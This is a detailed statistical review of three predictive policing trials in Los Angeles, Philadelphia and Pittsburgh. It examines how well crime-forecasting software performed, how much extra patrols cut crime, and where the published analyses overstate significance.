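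The algorithm's map also changed much less than the analyst's. In Southwest, on average 97 per cent of the algorithm's boxes were in the same place the next day, 75 per cent after 15 days and 62 per cent after 30. For the analyst's boxes, the figures were 27 per cent the next day and 3 per cent after 30 days. Most of the ETAS boxes hardly moved, although Mohler and colleagues present ETAS as a way to anticipate moving hot spots. In effect, the Los Angeles study compared a map of mostly chronic hot spots with a map of the previous week's crimes.

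A few days of crime in a small cell are mostly noise, so it makes sense that none of the three analysts did significantly better or worse than a seven-day count. Depending on the division, between 8 and 19 per cent of their boxes were in cells that had no crime during the trial. Mohler and colleagues suggest that people struggle to keep enough places in mind to choose 20 good ones for every shift.

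The trial did not include the obvious alternative to ETAS, a simple count of each cell's crimes over the same 365 days. The model reduces to that count if θ is zero, so comparing the two would show how much the triggering term adds. Mohler and colleagues cite earlier tests on past records in which statistical models beat standard hot spot maps, including chronic hot spot maps for homicide in Chicago. But in Pittsburgh, where researchers tested a self-exciting model on serious violence, the twelve-month count performed best. Part of the algorithm's advantage over the analysts, perhaps most of it, may have come from using a year of data instead of a week.

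### Did the patrols prevent more crime?

Officers spent an average of 617 minutes a day in the boxes on algorithm days and 552 on analyst days, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. The average stop lasted 20 minutes. To estimate the effect on crime, Mohler and colleagues fitted a regression of the form

Y = a + βX + error

where Y is a division's target crimes in a day, X is the number of minutes that officers spent in boxes, and a is that division's expected crime with no such patrol. They fitted it separately to algorithm days and analyst days. Converted to crimes prevented per 1,000 minutes of patrol, the results were:

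| | Crimes prevented per 1,000 minutes | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's map | 0.98 | 0.14 to 1.82 |
| Analyst's map | 0.47 | −0.54 to 1.47 |
| Difference | 0.51 | −0.80 to 1.82 |

At the average amount of patrol, the slope for algorithm days implies 4.3 fewer crimes per division per week, a reduction of 7.4 per cent, with an interval from about 1 to 14 per cent. This is the trial's best-known result. The estimated reduction for analyst days was less than half as large and was not significant.

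These results do not show that patrols worked better with the algorithm's map than with the analyst's. A significant estimate and a non-significant one can easily be compatible with the same true effect. The right test is of the difference between them, which the paper does not report. The difference is 0.51, with a standard error of 0.67 and a p-value of 0.44. If the two maps were equally good for preventing crime, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 44% of the time.

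Another weakness of the 7.4 per cent figure is that the researchers randomised which map officers used, but not how long officers spent in the boxes. Officers went there when they had no calls to answer, so on days with many burglaries they would have had less time to patrol. Crime would then be higher on days with less patrol even if patrol had no effect. Mohler and colleagues suggest that new calls for service determined how long officers stayed, because the lengths of the stops followed the pattern that random interruptions would produce. Patrol time in Foothill and Southwest also increased over the trial, so any downward trend in crime there would look like an effect of patrol.

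These problems affect both maps. If they bias the two slopes about equally, the bias largely cancels out in the difference between them, but that difference was not significant.

An intention-to-treat comparison of algorithm days with analyst days avoids the problem with patrol time. The paper does not include one, but its crime counts allow a rough version:

| Division | Algorithm days | Crimes per day | Analyst days | Crimes per day |
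|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 62 | 5.6 | 62 | 5.6 |
| North Hollywood | 70 | 8.7 | 82 | 8.9 |
| Southwest | 117 | 8.4 | 117 | 8.4 |

Crime across the three divisions was about 1 per cent lower on algorithm days, with a 95 per cent interval from roughly 7 per cent lower to 5 per cent higher. The counts may be slightly incomplete, because they cover only shifts with a full set of 20 boxes, but the regressions imply almost the same difference at average patrol levels.

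This near-zero result is consistent with the algorithm having a small advantage over the analyst. If the algorithm's map cut crime by 7.4 per cent and the analyst's by 3.5 per cent, as the two slopes suggest, crime should have been about 4 per cent lower on algorithm days, which is well inside the interval. Detecting a difference that small with reasonable confidence would take about five times as many days.

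Crime inside the boxes also fell by much less than the 7.4 per cent figure implies. In Southwest, the algorithm's boxes had 46 crimes on days when officers did not use them and 38 on days when they did. A drop of eight could easily be due to chance. The regression implies about 70 fewer crimes over 117 days at average patrol levels, so nearly nine in ten of the prevented crimes would have to be outside the boxes.

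Mohler and colleagues suggest how deterrence might spread: an offender who lives or works nearby sees an officer and lies low for a few hours, and if he sees another officer when he comes out, the effect lasts longer. Other trials have also found diffusion of benefits, though usually in the next street or two and not across a whole police division. If patrols do deter crime across a whole division, the exact position of the boxes and the accuracy of the forecast matter less.

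If the effects of patrols carried over from one day to the next, they could have hidden a real advantage for the algorithm. Its boxes mostly stayed in the same places from day to day, so patrols on an algorithm day may have reduced crime there on the following analyst day. Mohler and colleagues assumed that the days were independent, citing Koper's work as evidence that a patrol's effects last about two hours. They suggest that future trials could leave buffer days between conditions or randomise whole weeks, but these designs would need longer trials.

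Officers may also have been able to tell the two kinds of map apart. They looked identical on paper, but one kind kept marking the same blocks while the other changed constantly. Patrol times were similar under the two conditions, which suggests that this did not greatly affect how much officers patrolled.

Mohler and colleagues projected that using ETAS across the whole Los Angeles Police Department would save $17.3 million a year, mostly in police and court costs and losses to victims. That figure compares patrols using ETAS with no patrols. They projected savings of $8.2 million for the analysts' maps, so switching from the maps to ETAS would save about $9 million a year, before the cost of the software. The $9 million estimate depends on the same uncertain difference between the two slopes.

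### PredPol and its critics

The trial grew out of a wider effort to bring forecasting into American policing. According to the R Street Institute, William Bratton, then the Los Angeles police chief, began working on this effort with federal officials in the late 2000s, and in 2009 the National Institute of Justice paid seven agencies to develop predictive models. The research behind ETAS also received public money, including grants from the National Science Foundation and US military research offices.

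*Who Benefits from the Crime?* (Benbouzid, 2016) describes how this research led to a company, PredPol. In 2010 two entrepreneurs from Santa Cruz, California, approached George Mohler, a mathematician, and Jeffrey Brantingham, an anthropologist, about commercialising their work. PredPol launched in 2012, while the Los Angeles trial was under way. It raised $1.3 million from private investors that year and another $2.4 million in 2014. To win early customers, it offered at least one police department a 60 per cent discount in return for help with positive publicity.

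Mohler and Brantingham co-founded PredPol, and three of the trial's other authors owned stock in it. The remaining two worked for the police forces in the trial, one as a commander in Los Angeles and the other as head of analysis in Kent. The paper discloses all of this. The random draw limited the researchers' control over the results, so the financial interests matter more for choices that the draw did not settle, such as estimating the effect from patrol time instead of comparing the two kinds of day, or leaving out a twelve-month count.

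PredPol used the accuracy result in its marketing about two years before the paper came out. In November 2013 its website advertised that the software had predicted twice as much crime as experienced analysts in randomised trials, beside a chart with no labels on its vertical axis. The technology news site Techdirt, in *'Predictive Policing' Company Uses Bad Stats, Contractually-Obligated Shills To Tout Unproven 'Successes'* (2013), objected that "twice as much" could mean 20 per cent against 10 per cent. The actual figures in Southwest were lower, at 4.7 per cent for the software and 2.1 per cent for the analysts.

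The most detailed criticism of the model came from David Marsan, a French seismologist whose work on aftershocks had influenced it. PredPol kept its code secret, so Benbouzid asked Marsan to apply Marsan's own version of the method to public data on burglaries in Chicago. Benbouzid's *Values and Consequences in Predictive Machine Evaluation* reports the results and Mohler's reply. In Marsan's best model, triggering accounted for only 1.7 per cent of burglaries. He doubted that such a model could do better than a simple hot spot map. He found that burglaries in 2015 had a different pattern from those in 2014, which makes past data a less reliable guide to future burglaries.

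Marsan sent his analysis to Mohler, who replied in September 2015 that the share of crimes triggered by earlier crimes varied widely between cities and types of crime, from zero to about a half. Mohler accepted that testing on separate data might favour a simpler model in some cases, but suggested that Marsan's model, with more than 30 parameters, might have fitted chance patterns in the Chicago data. He agreed that the changing background rate was important, and called separating contagion from outside changes in crime a "somewhat open problem".

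The forecasts differ greatly across the range that Mohler gave for θ. In the example with a background rate of 0.01, a crime yesterday would raise the rate to 0.055 if θ were 0.5. If θ were 0.017, in line with Marsan's estimate, the rate would rise to less than 0.012, and the map would be almost the same as one based on a count of the past year's crimes. The trial paper does not report the θ that the model estimated in Los Angeles or Kent. The selected boxes changed slowly, which suggests that the model chose them mainly for their background rates.

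CORTECS, a French research group, also found that standard algorithms scored almost as well as PredPol's on Chicago data. It could compare only published scores because it had no access to the software.

Independent assessments of the trial differ. In its *Micro Places* database, the Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy rates the study "very rigorous" and the patrols "effective". That rating fits the random assignment of days better than it fits the 7.4 per cent estimate, which depends on patrol time that was not randomised. Lee's table of the six strongest studies of place-based forecasting, in the National Academies workshop proceedings, omits the Los Angeles trial, and the proceedings include no explanation. In its 2018 review of proactive policing, a National Academies committee found too few rigorous studies to conclude whether crime prediction software works. The committee added that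 predictive policing was hard to distinguish from ordinary hot spot policing in small areas.

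## The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment

*The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) tested different police responses to crime forecasts in 2015 and 2016. One program, HunchLab, made all the forecasts, and the response varied by district, whereas in Los Angeles officers had the same instructions every day and only the map changed. Control districts kept ordinary policing. In the others, police told officers about the forecast areas at roll call, sent a marked car there, or sent an unmarked one. The marked cars had the best result, with 31 per cent less property crime than in the control districts, but the forecast areas had so little crime that chance could easily explain the difference.

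### How HunchLab made its forecasts

Azavea, a Philadelphia software company, built HunchLab and sold it in 2018 to ShotSpotter, which renamed it Missions. Azavea's *HunchLab* (2014), a guide for police departments, presents the program as a way to combine several theories of crime in one forecast.

For each 500-foot grid cell, HunchLab used crime counts over six periods, from the past 28 days to the past 364, and trends over the last 3, 7 and 14 days to detect near repeats. It added features of the place, such as zoning, bus stop density and distance to the nearest school, and census measures such as household income, rent and vacant homes. It also used the day of the week, the time of year and the police shift. The long counts would identify chronic hot spots and the short trends would identify temporary ones, but the program combined them in a single score.

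HunchLab calculated that score with boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts cells by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a cell had at least two burglaries in the past year, and gives each resulting group a prediction. A single small tree is crude, so boosting adds several hundred, each fitted to the errors that the earlier trees left. In its usual form, the score after m trees is

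Fₘ(x) = Fₘ₋₁(x) + η hₘ(x)

where x stands for the cell's predictors, hₘ is the new tree, and η is a small fraction that limits how much one tree can change the score. Suppose the first tree gives every cell with two past burglaries a 2 per cent chance of a crime during the shift. If the true figure is 4 per cent near subway entrances and 1 per cent elsewhere, the next tree can raise the first group's scores and lower the rest.

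HunchLab used cross-validation, which tests a model on records held back from its training, to decide when to stop adding trees, because a model with too many would fit chance patterns in the old records. It then converted the scores into expected numbers of crimes and flagged the cells with the highest numbers.

Nobody can now check which predictors mattered in Philadelphia, because the log files were no longer available after the sale to ShotSpotter. Past crime may have accounted for most of the forecasts' accuracy. At the workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), Ratcliffe described a Swedish study in which past crime alone predicted well, although other variables improved the forecasts.

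Another reason Azavea used data other than crime was that successful patrols lower a cell's crime count but do not change features such as bus stops. Including these features should weaken the feedback between patrols and forecasts, but only if the model gives them substantial weight.

Police would normally let HunchLab flag as many cells as they could patrol, choosing those anywhere in the city with the most forecast crime for the effort involved. Ratcliffe and colleagues imposed two constraints that made it less accurate. It had to flag exactly three cells, called mission grids, in every district on every shift. Quiet districts therefore got three even when a crime was unlikely, and the worst districts got only three. The program also varied its choice slightly at random among the top cells, because officers in another city had complained that returning to the same place was boring. But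 if risk is mostly chronic, the same cells should come up day after day, as they did on the algorithm's maps in Los Angeles.

### Four kinds of policing in twenty districts

The trial covered 20 of Philadelphia's 22 police districts, leaving out the airport and the district with the least crime. The researchers ranked the districts by crime severity, socioeconomic status and the percentage of residents who were white, with crime severity given double weight. They divided the list into five blocks of four similar districts and randomly assigned one district in each block to each of the four arms.

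Control districts had no access to the forecasts. In awareness districts, officers heard at roll call where the mission grids were and gave them attention when they could. Marked-car and unmarked-car districts had the same briefing and also assigned a car to the grids, usually with two officers, who did not have to answer calls elsewhere. Marked cars were meant to deter offenders by being seen. Officers in unmarked cars, often in plain clothes, were supposed to watch for offenders and catch them, although some officers suspected that residents had learned to recognise the cars. Unlike the later Pittsburgh trial, this one did not compare cars with foot patrols.

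The property-crime phase covered burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, from 8 a.m. to 4 p.m. daily from 1 June to 29 August 2015 (90 days). After a break for a visit by Pope Francis, the researchers randomised the districts again for the violence phase, which covered serious violent crime from 6 p.m. to 2 a.m. daily from 1 November 2015 to 31 January 2016 (92 days). The archive record for the data, *Policing Predicted Crime Areas* (Ratcliffe and Taylor, 2025), lists 450 district shifts per arm in the summer and 460 in the winter.

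The cars had no tracking devices, so researchers rode along on 101 shifts and noted every 15 minutes what the officers were doing. At least half of the observed cars were in the patrol areas for only about three and a half hours of the eight-hour shift. If a crew made an arrest or a car broke down, the district sometimes had no replacement. Even the planned patrol time, 56 hours a week for three grids, was less than the 80 hours a week planned for each beat in the city's 2009 foot patrol trial.

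Many officers disliked the work. *Conflicts and congruencies between predictive policing and the patrol officer's craft* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and Fisher, 2019) reports that some were angry about leaving calls to overstretched colleagues. Others distrusted the forecasts. Two officers complained that a homicide had happened a block outside a grid and that the grid had not moved afterwards. But some liked the assignment, including a long-serving officer who patrolled streets in her own district for the first time.

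The ride-alongs also led the researchers to change where they counted crimes. A 500-foot cell is little more than one city block, and because many streets were one-way, officers had to keep leaving the cell to drive back in. The researchers had planned to count crimes only in the three mission grids, but decided to include every adjoining cell in a larger "treatment area". Three separate grids with all their neighbours would make 27 cells, but because some overlapped, the average was about 20.

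The researchers added up the crimes in each district's treatment areas during the patrol shift each week. Twenty districts over 14 weeks gave 280 district-weeks in each phase. The totals included every crime in the shift whether or not the car had turned up, which makes this an intention-to-treat analysis. The trial was smaller than the figure of 280 suggests, because the random draw assigned only five districts to each arm. Another week of data from the same district provides more information about that district than about the patrols, so the regression gives each district its own underlying level of crime.

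### How accurate the forecasts were

Ratcliffe and colleagues judged HunchLab on the control districts, where no extra patrols could have prevented the crimes it forecast. They used the prediction accuracy index,

PAI = (n / N) / (a / A)

where n is the number of crimes in the flagged area, N is the number in the whole district, and a and A are the sizes of the flagged area and the district. In the summer phase, the control districts had 489 property crimes during the patrol shift, of which 68 were in the treatment areas. That is 13.9 per cent of the crime in 6.8 per cent of the land, so the index is 2.0. Areas of the same size chosen at random would score about 1.

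As in Maidstone, the index depends heavily on the size of the district. Two of the control districts each had 16.3 per cent of their property crime in the treatment areas. These areas made up 12.9 per cent of one district, giving an index of 1.3, and 2.6 per cent of the other, giving an index of 6.3.

The prediction efficiency index instead compares a forecast with the best that anyone could have made using the same amount of land:

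PEI = n / n*

Here n* is the largest number of crimes that three cells could have captured on that shift, so a perfect forecast scores 1. If two burglaries happened in different parts of a district and the forecast captured one, the index is 0.5, because well-placed cells would have captured both.

Ratcliffe and colleagues report average accuracy indices between 8 and 25, and efficiency indices between 0.18 and 0.33, for the mission grids alone in the five control districts. These averages appear to be much too high. *Was the pope to blame?* (Taylor and Ratcliffe, 2020) reports that a property crime occurred in a mission grid on only 15 of 450 control shifts (3.3 per cent). The control districts had at least one property crime on 274 shifts. Since the efficiency index can't exceed 1 on any shift, its average over those 274 could be no more than about 0.05. The published numbers would make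 sense if the researchers had counted crimes in the whole treatment area but divided by the area of the grids.

After a rough correction, the blocks HunchLab selected contained about 3 per cent of the crime in about 1 per cent of the land, an accuracy index of around 3. ETAS scored a similar 3.5 in Southwest Los Angeles. HunchLab did better than chance, but nearly all the crime occurred outside the three blocks it selected in each district.

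### Property crime

The researchers fitted Bayesian models, which give a range that has a 95 per cent probability of containing the effect if the model's assumptions hold. Compared with the control districts, property crime in the treatment areas was as follows:

| Arm | Difference in property crime | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Roll-call awareness | 11% more | 57% less to 175% more |
| Marked car | 31% less | 73% less to 78% more |
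| Unmarked car | 13% more | 57% less to 184% more |

Ratcliffe and colleagues report a p-value of 0.21 for the marked cars and describe it as two-tailed. It appears to be one-tailed, because their estimate and its margin of error imply a two-tailed value of about 0.42. If so, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about four times in ten.

They are more confident in their abstract, where they write that marked cars "showed substantial benefits for property crime" and report a 40 per cent reduction in the eight hours after the patrols, which was not significant either. Later in the paper, they describe the evidence for marked cars as modest.

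The researchers concentrate on the size of the effect for two main reasons. First, the areas had so little crime that even a useful patrol's effect would probably not have been statistically significant. Second, they had every recorded crime in these districts, not a sample, and wanted to know what had happened there rather than generalise to other places.

A real effect could have missed statistical significance because the counts were low, but low counts also make the 31 per cent estimate unreliable. When a small trial produces a large estimate, chance has usually inflated it, and this estimate came from the most favourable of six comparisons across the two phases.

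Even complete records can't show how much crime the same districts would have had without the patrols, so the number of crimes prevented remains uncertain. The treatment areas in the control districts had between 8 and 22 property crimes each over the summer. Replacing one control district with another could therefore have changed the control total by up to 14 crimes, while a 31 per cent reduction from a total of 68 is only about 21.

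The difference looks larger in the mission grids, where a property crime occurred on 15 control shifts and six marked-car shifts. Taylor and Ratcliffe treat this 60 per cent drop as a practical success. But the awareness districts, which had no extra car, had about 21 shifts with a property crime. The roll-call briefing is unlikely to have caused crime, so the gap between 15 and 21 is probably chance, and the gap between 15 and six is not much bigger.

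Taylor and Ratcliffe also looked for an effect across whole districts by smoothing two and a half years of weekly property crime counts. Crime dipped below its expected range during the trial only in the marked-car districts. The dip started before the patrols did. Taylor and Ratcliffe attribute this partly to the smoothing and call the analysis exploratory. In a web summary of the trial, *Philadelphia Predictive Policing Experiment*, Ratcliffe (2024) puts the district-wide reduction at 3 to 8 per cent.

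An effect that large would be surprising. At the city's overall rate, an average district would have about 560 property crimes in three months, so the reduction would be between 17 and 45 crimes. Ratcliffe estimates that the marked cars prevented three crimes per district in the treatment areas. Most of the benefit would have to come from other streets or other hours, which was also a problem with the Los Angeles estimate.

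Even if the patrols did prevent the three crimes, they were expensive. Ratcliffe calculates that putting a marked car in each of 21 districts for one shift every day would prevent 256 property crimes a year. That is about half a per cent of the city's total, or one crime for every 30 eight-hour car shifts. The department paid nothing extra during the trial because it moved officers and cars from other duties, but this may have slowed its response to calls elsewhere.

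CrimeSolutions' *Philadelphia Predictive Policing Experiment* rates the programme "Ineffective". It says that a 46 per cent drop in property crime with marked cars and increases in violence in two arms were statistically significant. But Ratcliffe and colleagues report that none of these differences was significant, and their 46 per cent figure is for the eight hours after the patrols. The rating is too firm, because the confidence intervals are wide enough to include both a large benefit and a large increase in crime.

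### Violence and statistical power

In the winter phase, violent crime in the treatment areas was higher than in the control areas by 56 per cent in the awareness districts, 24 per cent in the marked-car districts and 4 per cent in the unmarked-car districts, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The odds of at least one violent crime in a week were 1.6 times as high in the awareness districts as in the control districts, with an interval from 0.5 to 5.5.

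Ratcliffe and colleagues warn against reading much into these increases, because the counts were tiny and no theory explains why the patrols would cause violence. That is sensible, but the same caution should apply to the reduction in property crime.

The violence phase shows why such a trial was very unlikely to succeed. Statistical power is the probability that a trial will find a significant effect if a real effect of a given size exists, and researchers usually aim for at least 80 per cent.

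Over the three months, the treatment areas in the five control districts had a total of 24 violent crimes. If marked cars cut violence by 20 per cent, which would be a very good result for police patrol, similar areas with marked cars would have about 19 on average, or five fewer.

Both counts also vary by chance. For rare independent events, the standard deviation of a count is roughly its square root, and the standard deviation of the difference between two counts is the square root of their sum:

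√(24 + 19.2) = 6.6

If patrols reduced violent crime by 20 per cent, the expected difference would be five crimes, which is smaller than the typical chance variation of 6.6. To reach significance against a control count of 24, the patrolled areas would need about 12 crimes or fewer, a reduction of half. The chance of that, which is the experiment's power, is only around 11 per cent. A power of 80 per cent would take about 350 violent crimes in the control areas, or nearly four years of patrols at the same rate.

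Even this is optimistic, because it treats the districts as interchangeable. The five control districts had 7, 4, 4, 8 and 1 violent crimes in their treatment areas, so the result depends heavily on which districts are assigned to which arm. Running the trial for longer would not change that.

Taylor and Ratcliffe worked out how different designs would have affected the property-crime phase. They assumed that marked cars really did reduce the share of shifts with a crime in a mission grid by 60 per cent, and they used one-sided tests, which make significance easier to reach:

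| Design | Power |
|---|---|
| As run | 14% |
| Twice as long | 14% |
| Marked cars in 15 districts instead of five | 24% |
| 23 districts in each of two arms | 32% |
| Patrol areas 5 times as large | 36% |
| Patrol areas 10 times as large | 63% |
| Patrol areas 15 times as large | 85% |

A second method, which simulated trials from the daily crime records, estimated statistical power at 25 per cent for the original design and more than 99 per cent for each design with larger areas. Doubling the length of the trial made almost no difference to power under either method, so the Pope's visit does not explain the weak result.

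The assumed effect came from the trial itself and is several times larger than most hot spot trials have found. With a smaller, more typical effect, every design in the table would have less power. Taylor and Ratcliffe also assumed that crime would rise in proportion to the size of the patrol areas and that the cars would be just as effective in larger areas. They acknowledge that both assumptions are generous. If the areas were 15 times the size, one car would have to cover 45 cells instead of three, and most of the added cells would have less crime than those HunchLab ranked highest.

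## The Pittsburgh trial of patrols at both kinds of hot spot

In Philadelphia, the comparison depended on which five districts were assigned to each arm. The Pittsburgh trial avoided this problem by switching every part of the city between treatment and control each week for a year. The hot spots that police patrolled had 71 serious violent crimes, compared with 95 in the control hot spots. Fitzpatrick and colleagues report this 25.3 per cent reduction as statistically significant, but they appear to have underestimated how much of it could be chance. Under a more suitable calculation, the reduction is just short of significance, and the separate result for temporary hot spots is far short of it.

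### Two halves of each zone

The Pittsburgh Bureau of Police has about 900 officers and divides the city into six zones, each with its own station and commander. The researchers split every zone into two halves with roughly the same area and the same amount of past violent crime. One half of each zone was the treatment area and the other was the control area. A random draw decided which half was treated first, and the halves swapped every week from 6 November 2017 to 4 November 2018, so each spent 26 weeks in treatment and 26 as a control.

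Each week the researchers forecast three chronic and three temporary hot spots in every half, using the twelve-month count for the chronic ones and the neural network for the temporary ones. They gave police only the forecasts for the treatment halves. Officers had 36 hot spots to patrol, covering 0.5 per cent of the city, while another 36 served as controls. Over the year each group had 1,872 cell-weeks, where a cell-week is one grid cell for one week.

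Unlike a design that assigns some places to patrol for the whole year, this crossover design compares each half of a zone with itself, so it does not matter if one half is more violent than the other. The remaining variation is mostly chance in when and where individual crimes happen.

The trial switched weekly for a year, but its schedule depended on few random draws. If each zone had its own draw, six draws fixed the whole year and could have produced only 64 schedules. One strict way to test a trial is to recalculate its result under every schedule the draws could have produced and see how unusual the real result is. With 64 schedules, that test can't give a two-sided p-value below about 0.03, even if the real result is the most extreme. Fitzpatrick and colleagues report several p-values below 0.001, but these also assume that crimes in different cells and weeks vary independently. That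 assumption is reasonable for rare crimes, but most of the trial's apparent precision comes from the statistical model rather than the random draws.

The researchers also tried to stop benefits or displaced crime from crossing between the groups. They excluded from the analysis any cell in a control half that touched a treatment hot spot, and any cell in a treatment half that touched a control hot spot.

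Police tried the programme in one zone from February 2017, then extended it to the other five before the study year began, which gave officers time to build up the number of patrols. *Research Interests*, an October 2017 statement by Neill, a co-author of the trial, describes maps on patrol-car computer terminals that showed forecast hot spots for both violent and property crime. At that point the team planned to measure the effect on both. The trial paper treats violence as the target and property crime as a secondary result.

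### How much patrol the hot spots received

The police bureau wanted officers to spend 15 minutes per shift at each hot spot, or 45 minutes a day. They averaged 35.5 minutes a day, about four-fifths of the goal, at chronic and temporary hot spots alike. That is a high share for officers who had no time set aside for the patrols and fitted them in between 911 calls.

Under bureau policy, officers were to talk to residents and avoid zero-tolerance enforcement. They could patrol a hot spot by car or on foot. Those on foot parked a marked car nearby to add to the visible police presence.

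The control hot spots were not free of patrols. Pittsburgh officers already made proactive patrols based on their own experience and on recent crimes, and they continued to do so during the trial. The average numbers of proactive patrols per hot spot per week were:

| | Treatment | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic hot spots | 13.8 | 2.6 |
| Temporary hot spots | 12.1 | 1.2 |
| All hot spots | 12.9 | 1.9 |

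The trial therefore measured the effect of about 11 extra patrols a week. If crime falls in proportion to the number of patrols, a comparison with hot spots that had no patrols would have shown an effect about a sixth larger.

The control column also shows that, without a forecast, officers visited chronic hot spots about twice as often as temporary ones. Carnegie Mellon University's *Pittsburgh Crime Hot Spot Project* presents the temporary forecasts as a way to find violent places that police may not have known about. The low number of visits to temporary hot spots fits that description, but it would also fit the simpler explanation that officers knew these places and did not consider them especially violent.

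### Violent crime at the two kinds of hot spot

Fitzpatrick and colleagues report the counts and percentages in the first three columns below. The last two columns come from a recalculation, not in their paper, that treats the crimes as rare independent events.

| Hot spots | Control | Treatment | Reduction | 95 per cent interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic | 80 | 61 | 23.8% | 45% fewer to 6% more | 0.11 |
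| Temporary | 15 | 10 | 33.3% | 70% fewer to 48% more | 0.4 |
| All | 95 | 71 | 25.3% | 45% fewer to 2% more | 0.06 |

This intention-to-treat comparison is the most trustworthy evidence from the trial.

In the control group, a chronic hot spot had a serious violent crime about once every 12 weeks, and a temporary one about once every 62 weeks. An average Pittsburgh cell had one about every 250 weeks. The temporary hot spots were around four times as violent as an average cell, and the chronic ones more than 20 times. Even when police had no forecast for a temporary hot spot, at least 98 per cent of weeks there passed without a serious violent crime.

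Fitzpatrick and colleagues stress that the percentage reduction was larger at temporary hot spots, though patrols prevented fewer crimes there. The difference in percentages means very little because the reduction at temporary hot spots was a fall from 15 crimes to 10. Three more crimes in the treated temporary hot spots would have made the reduction 13 per cent instead of 33 per cent.

Patrols at chronic hot spots apparently prevented 19 crimes. Patrols at temporary hot spots could not have matched this even by stopping all violence there, because the temporary control hot spots had only 15 crimes in the whole year. Forecasting accuracy, more than anything officers did on the street, therefore limited the total violence that patrols at temporary hot spots could prevent.

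Dropping the temporary hot spots and doubling the number of chronic ones would have gained little, because the next chronic cells down the list are less violent than those already chosen. The mixed list captured only about 22 fewer crimes a year than a purely chronic one would have. If patrols prevent about a quarter of the crimes they cover, spreading them more widely meant preventing five or six fewer crimes a year.

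The trial tested patrols rather than forecasts, because it had no comparison group of hot spots chosen by zone commanders or from a simple pin map. The forecasts did identify dangerous places, since the control hot spots had more than 12 times the violence of an average area of the same size.

### The margin of error

The p-value of 0.06 for all hot spots conflicts with the paper, which gives a much smaller one. The recalculation is simple enough to follow by hand. As in the power calculation for Philadelphia, the typical chance variation in the difference is the square root of the two counts added together:

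√(95 + 71) = 12.9

The observed difference of 24 crimes is 1.86 times its standard error. If patrols had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, about 6 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent interval runs from 49 fewer crimes to one more.

The control hot spots averaged 0.0507 violent crimes per cell-week and the treatment hot spots 0.0379, a difference of 0.0128. Based on the standard deviations among hot spots that Fitzpatrick and colleagues report, the standard error of this difference is about 0.0069, so the difference is again about 1.9 times its standard error. The published confidence interval is less than a third as wide as the one this standard error gives.

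The likely reason is the regression that they used:

Y = β₀ + β₁(HS × D × T) + β₂HS + α + δ + error

Here Y is the number of violent crimes in a cell in one week. HS is 1 if the cell was a hot spot that week and 0 otherwise, T is 1 if its half of the zone was in treatment, and D is the number of proactive patrols. The terms α and δ adjust for the half of the zone and for the week. The coefficient β₂ measures how much more violent hot spots are than other cells, and β₁ measures how much each patrol changes that difference. Another version leaves out D and compares treatment with control directly.

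The regression covers the whole city, or around 364,000 cell-weeks, of which hot spots make up about 1 per cent. Fitzpatrick and colleagues fitted it by ordinary least squares, which in its standard form assumes that the typical size of the random error is the same in every row of data and estimates that size from all the rows together.

In Pittsburgh the errors were far from equal. An ordinary cell has no violent crime in almost any week, so there is almost nothing to vary. The same square-root rule, applied to the weekly averages, gives:

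| | Average violent crimes per week | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Average cell in the city | 0.0040 | 0.063 |
| Treatment hot spot | 0.0379 | 0.19 |
| Control hot spot | 0.0507 | 0.23 |

Ordinary cells make up 99 per cent of the rows, so they determine the overall estimate of about 0.063. The regression applies this estimate to the hot spots, where the actual variation is more than three times as large, so the standard errors for the hot spot results are too small by the same factor.

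One of the published results provides a check on this explanation. Fitzpatrick and colleagues estimate the coefficient β₂ at 0.0431, with an interval from 0.040 to 0.046, which implies a standard error of about 0.0015. Dividing 0.063 by the square root of the 1,872 control cell-weeks also gives 0.0015. Replacing 0.063 with the actual variation in the control hot spots would give about 0.005.

Analysts commonly deal with unequal errors by using "robust" standard errors, which allow the size of the error to differ from row to row, or "clustered" ones, which also allow for crimes that bunch together in the same place. Fitzpatrick and colleagues mention neither. They could also have used a model designed for counts, or restricted the regression to the hot spots.

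This problem affects only the margin of error, so the best estimate is still 24 fewer crimes. A p-value of 0.06 is some evidence that patrols worked, but much weaker evidence than a p-value below 0.001. The interval covers a wide range of effects and easily includes the 5 to 10 per cent reduction that seems realistic from other patrol trials. If violent crimes come in bursts, such as two shootings in one dispute, the true interval is somewhat wider.

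The counts for temporary hot spots are so small that it's better to calculate the probability exactly. If patrols made no difference, each of the 25 crimes would have been equally likely to fall in either group. A split at least as uneven as 15 to 10 would then happen about 42 per cent of the time. Carnegie Mellon University's account of the trial gives the 34 per cent drop at temporary hot spots but not the number of crimes.

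Low statistical power, which Taylor and Ratcliffe examined in Philadelphia, was less of a problem in Pittsburgh because the trial had 166 violent crimes to compare. Even so, if patrols reduced violence by a quarter, a trial of this size would have had slightly less than an even chance of producing a statistically significant result. If they reduced it by 10 per cent, the chance would have been about one in nine, and police would have had to continue the trial for around 16 years to raise it to 80 per cent.

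No journal seems to have published the trial. A New York University web page lists the paper by Fitzpatrick and colleagues as published in the *Journal of Quantitative Criminology* in 2020, but Neill's CV, which has entries up to late 2025, still lists it as "submitted for publication". No reanalysis appears to have been published either, though anyone with the weekly counts for each cell could recalculate the standard errors in an afternoon.

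### Effects that last into the next week

A crossover trial works only if the treatment stops having an effect when it ends. Medical researchers often leave a gap, called a washout period, between one drug and the next. The Pittsburgh trial had no such gap, so a chronic hot spot that police patrolled on Sunday could be a control on Monday.

Fitzpatrick and colleagues expected the problem to be negligible because they assumed that deterrence fades within an hour or two. Other evidence is mixed. According to a research summary from the US Bureau of Justice Assistance, deterrence did not last in any of the Philadelphia foot patrol beats once the patrols ended, and Bland and colleagues found no lasting deterrence in Bedfordshire. But Barnes and colleagues found a four-day effect in their trial, and Santos (2020) found that reductions in property crime at short-lived hot spots held for two months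 after police stopped responding to them.

If deterrence lasts, the Pittsburgh trial could understate the patrols' effect considerably. Suppose the full effect of a week's patrols continued for the first four days of the following week and then disappeared. For a hot spot that alternated between the two groups, a true reduction of 44 per cent would appear as a 25 per cent reduction. If the effect continued at full strength for two months, the two groups would look the same.

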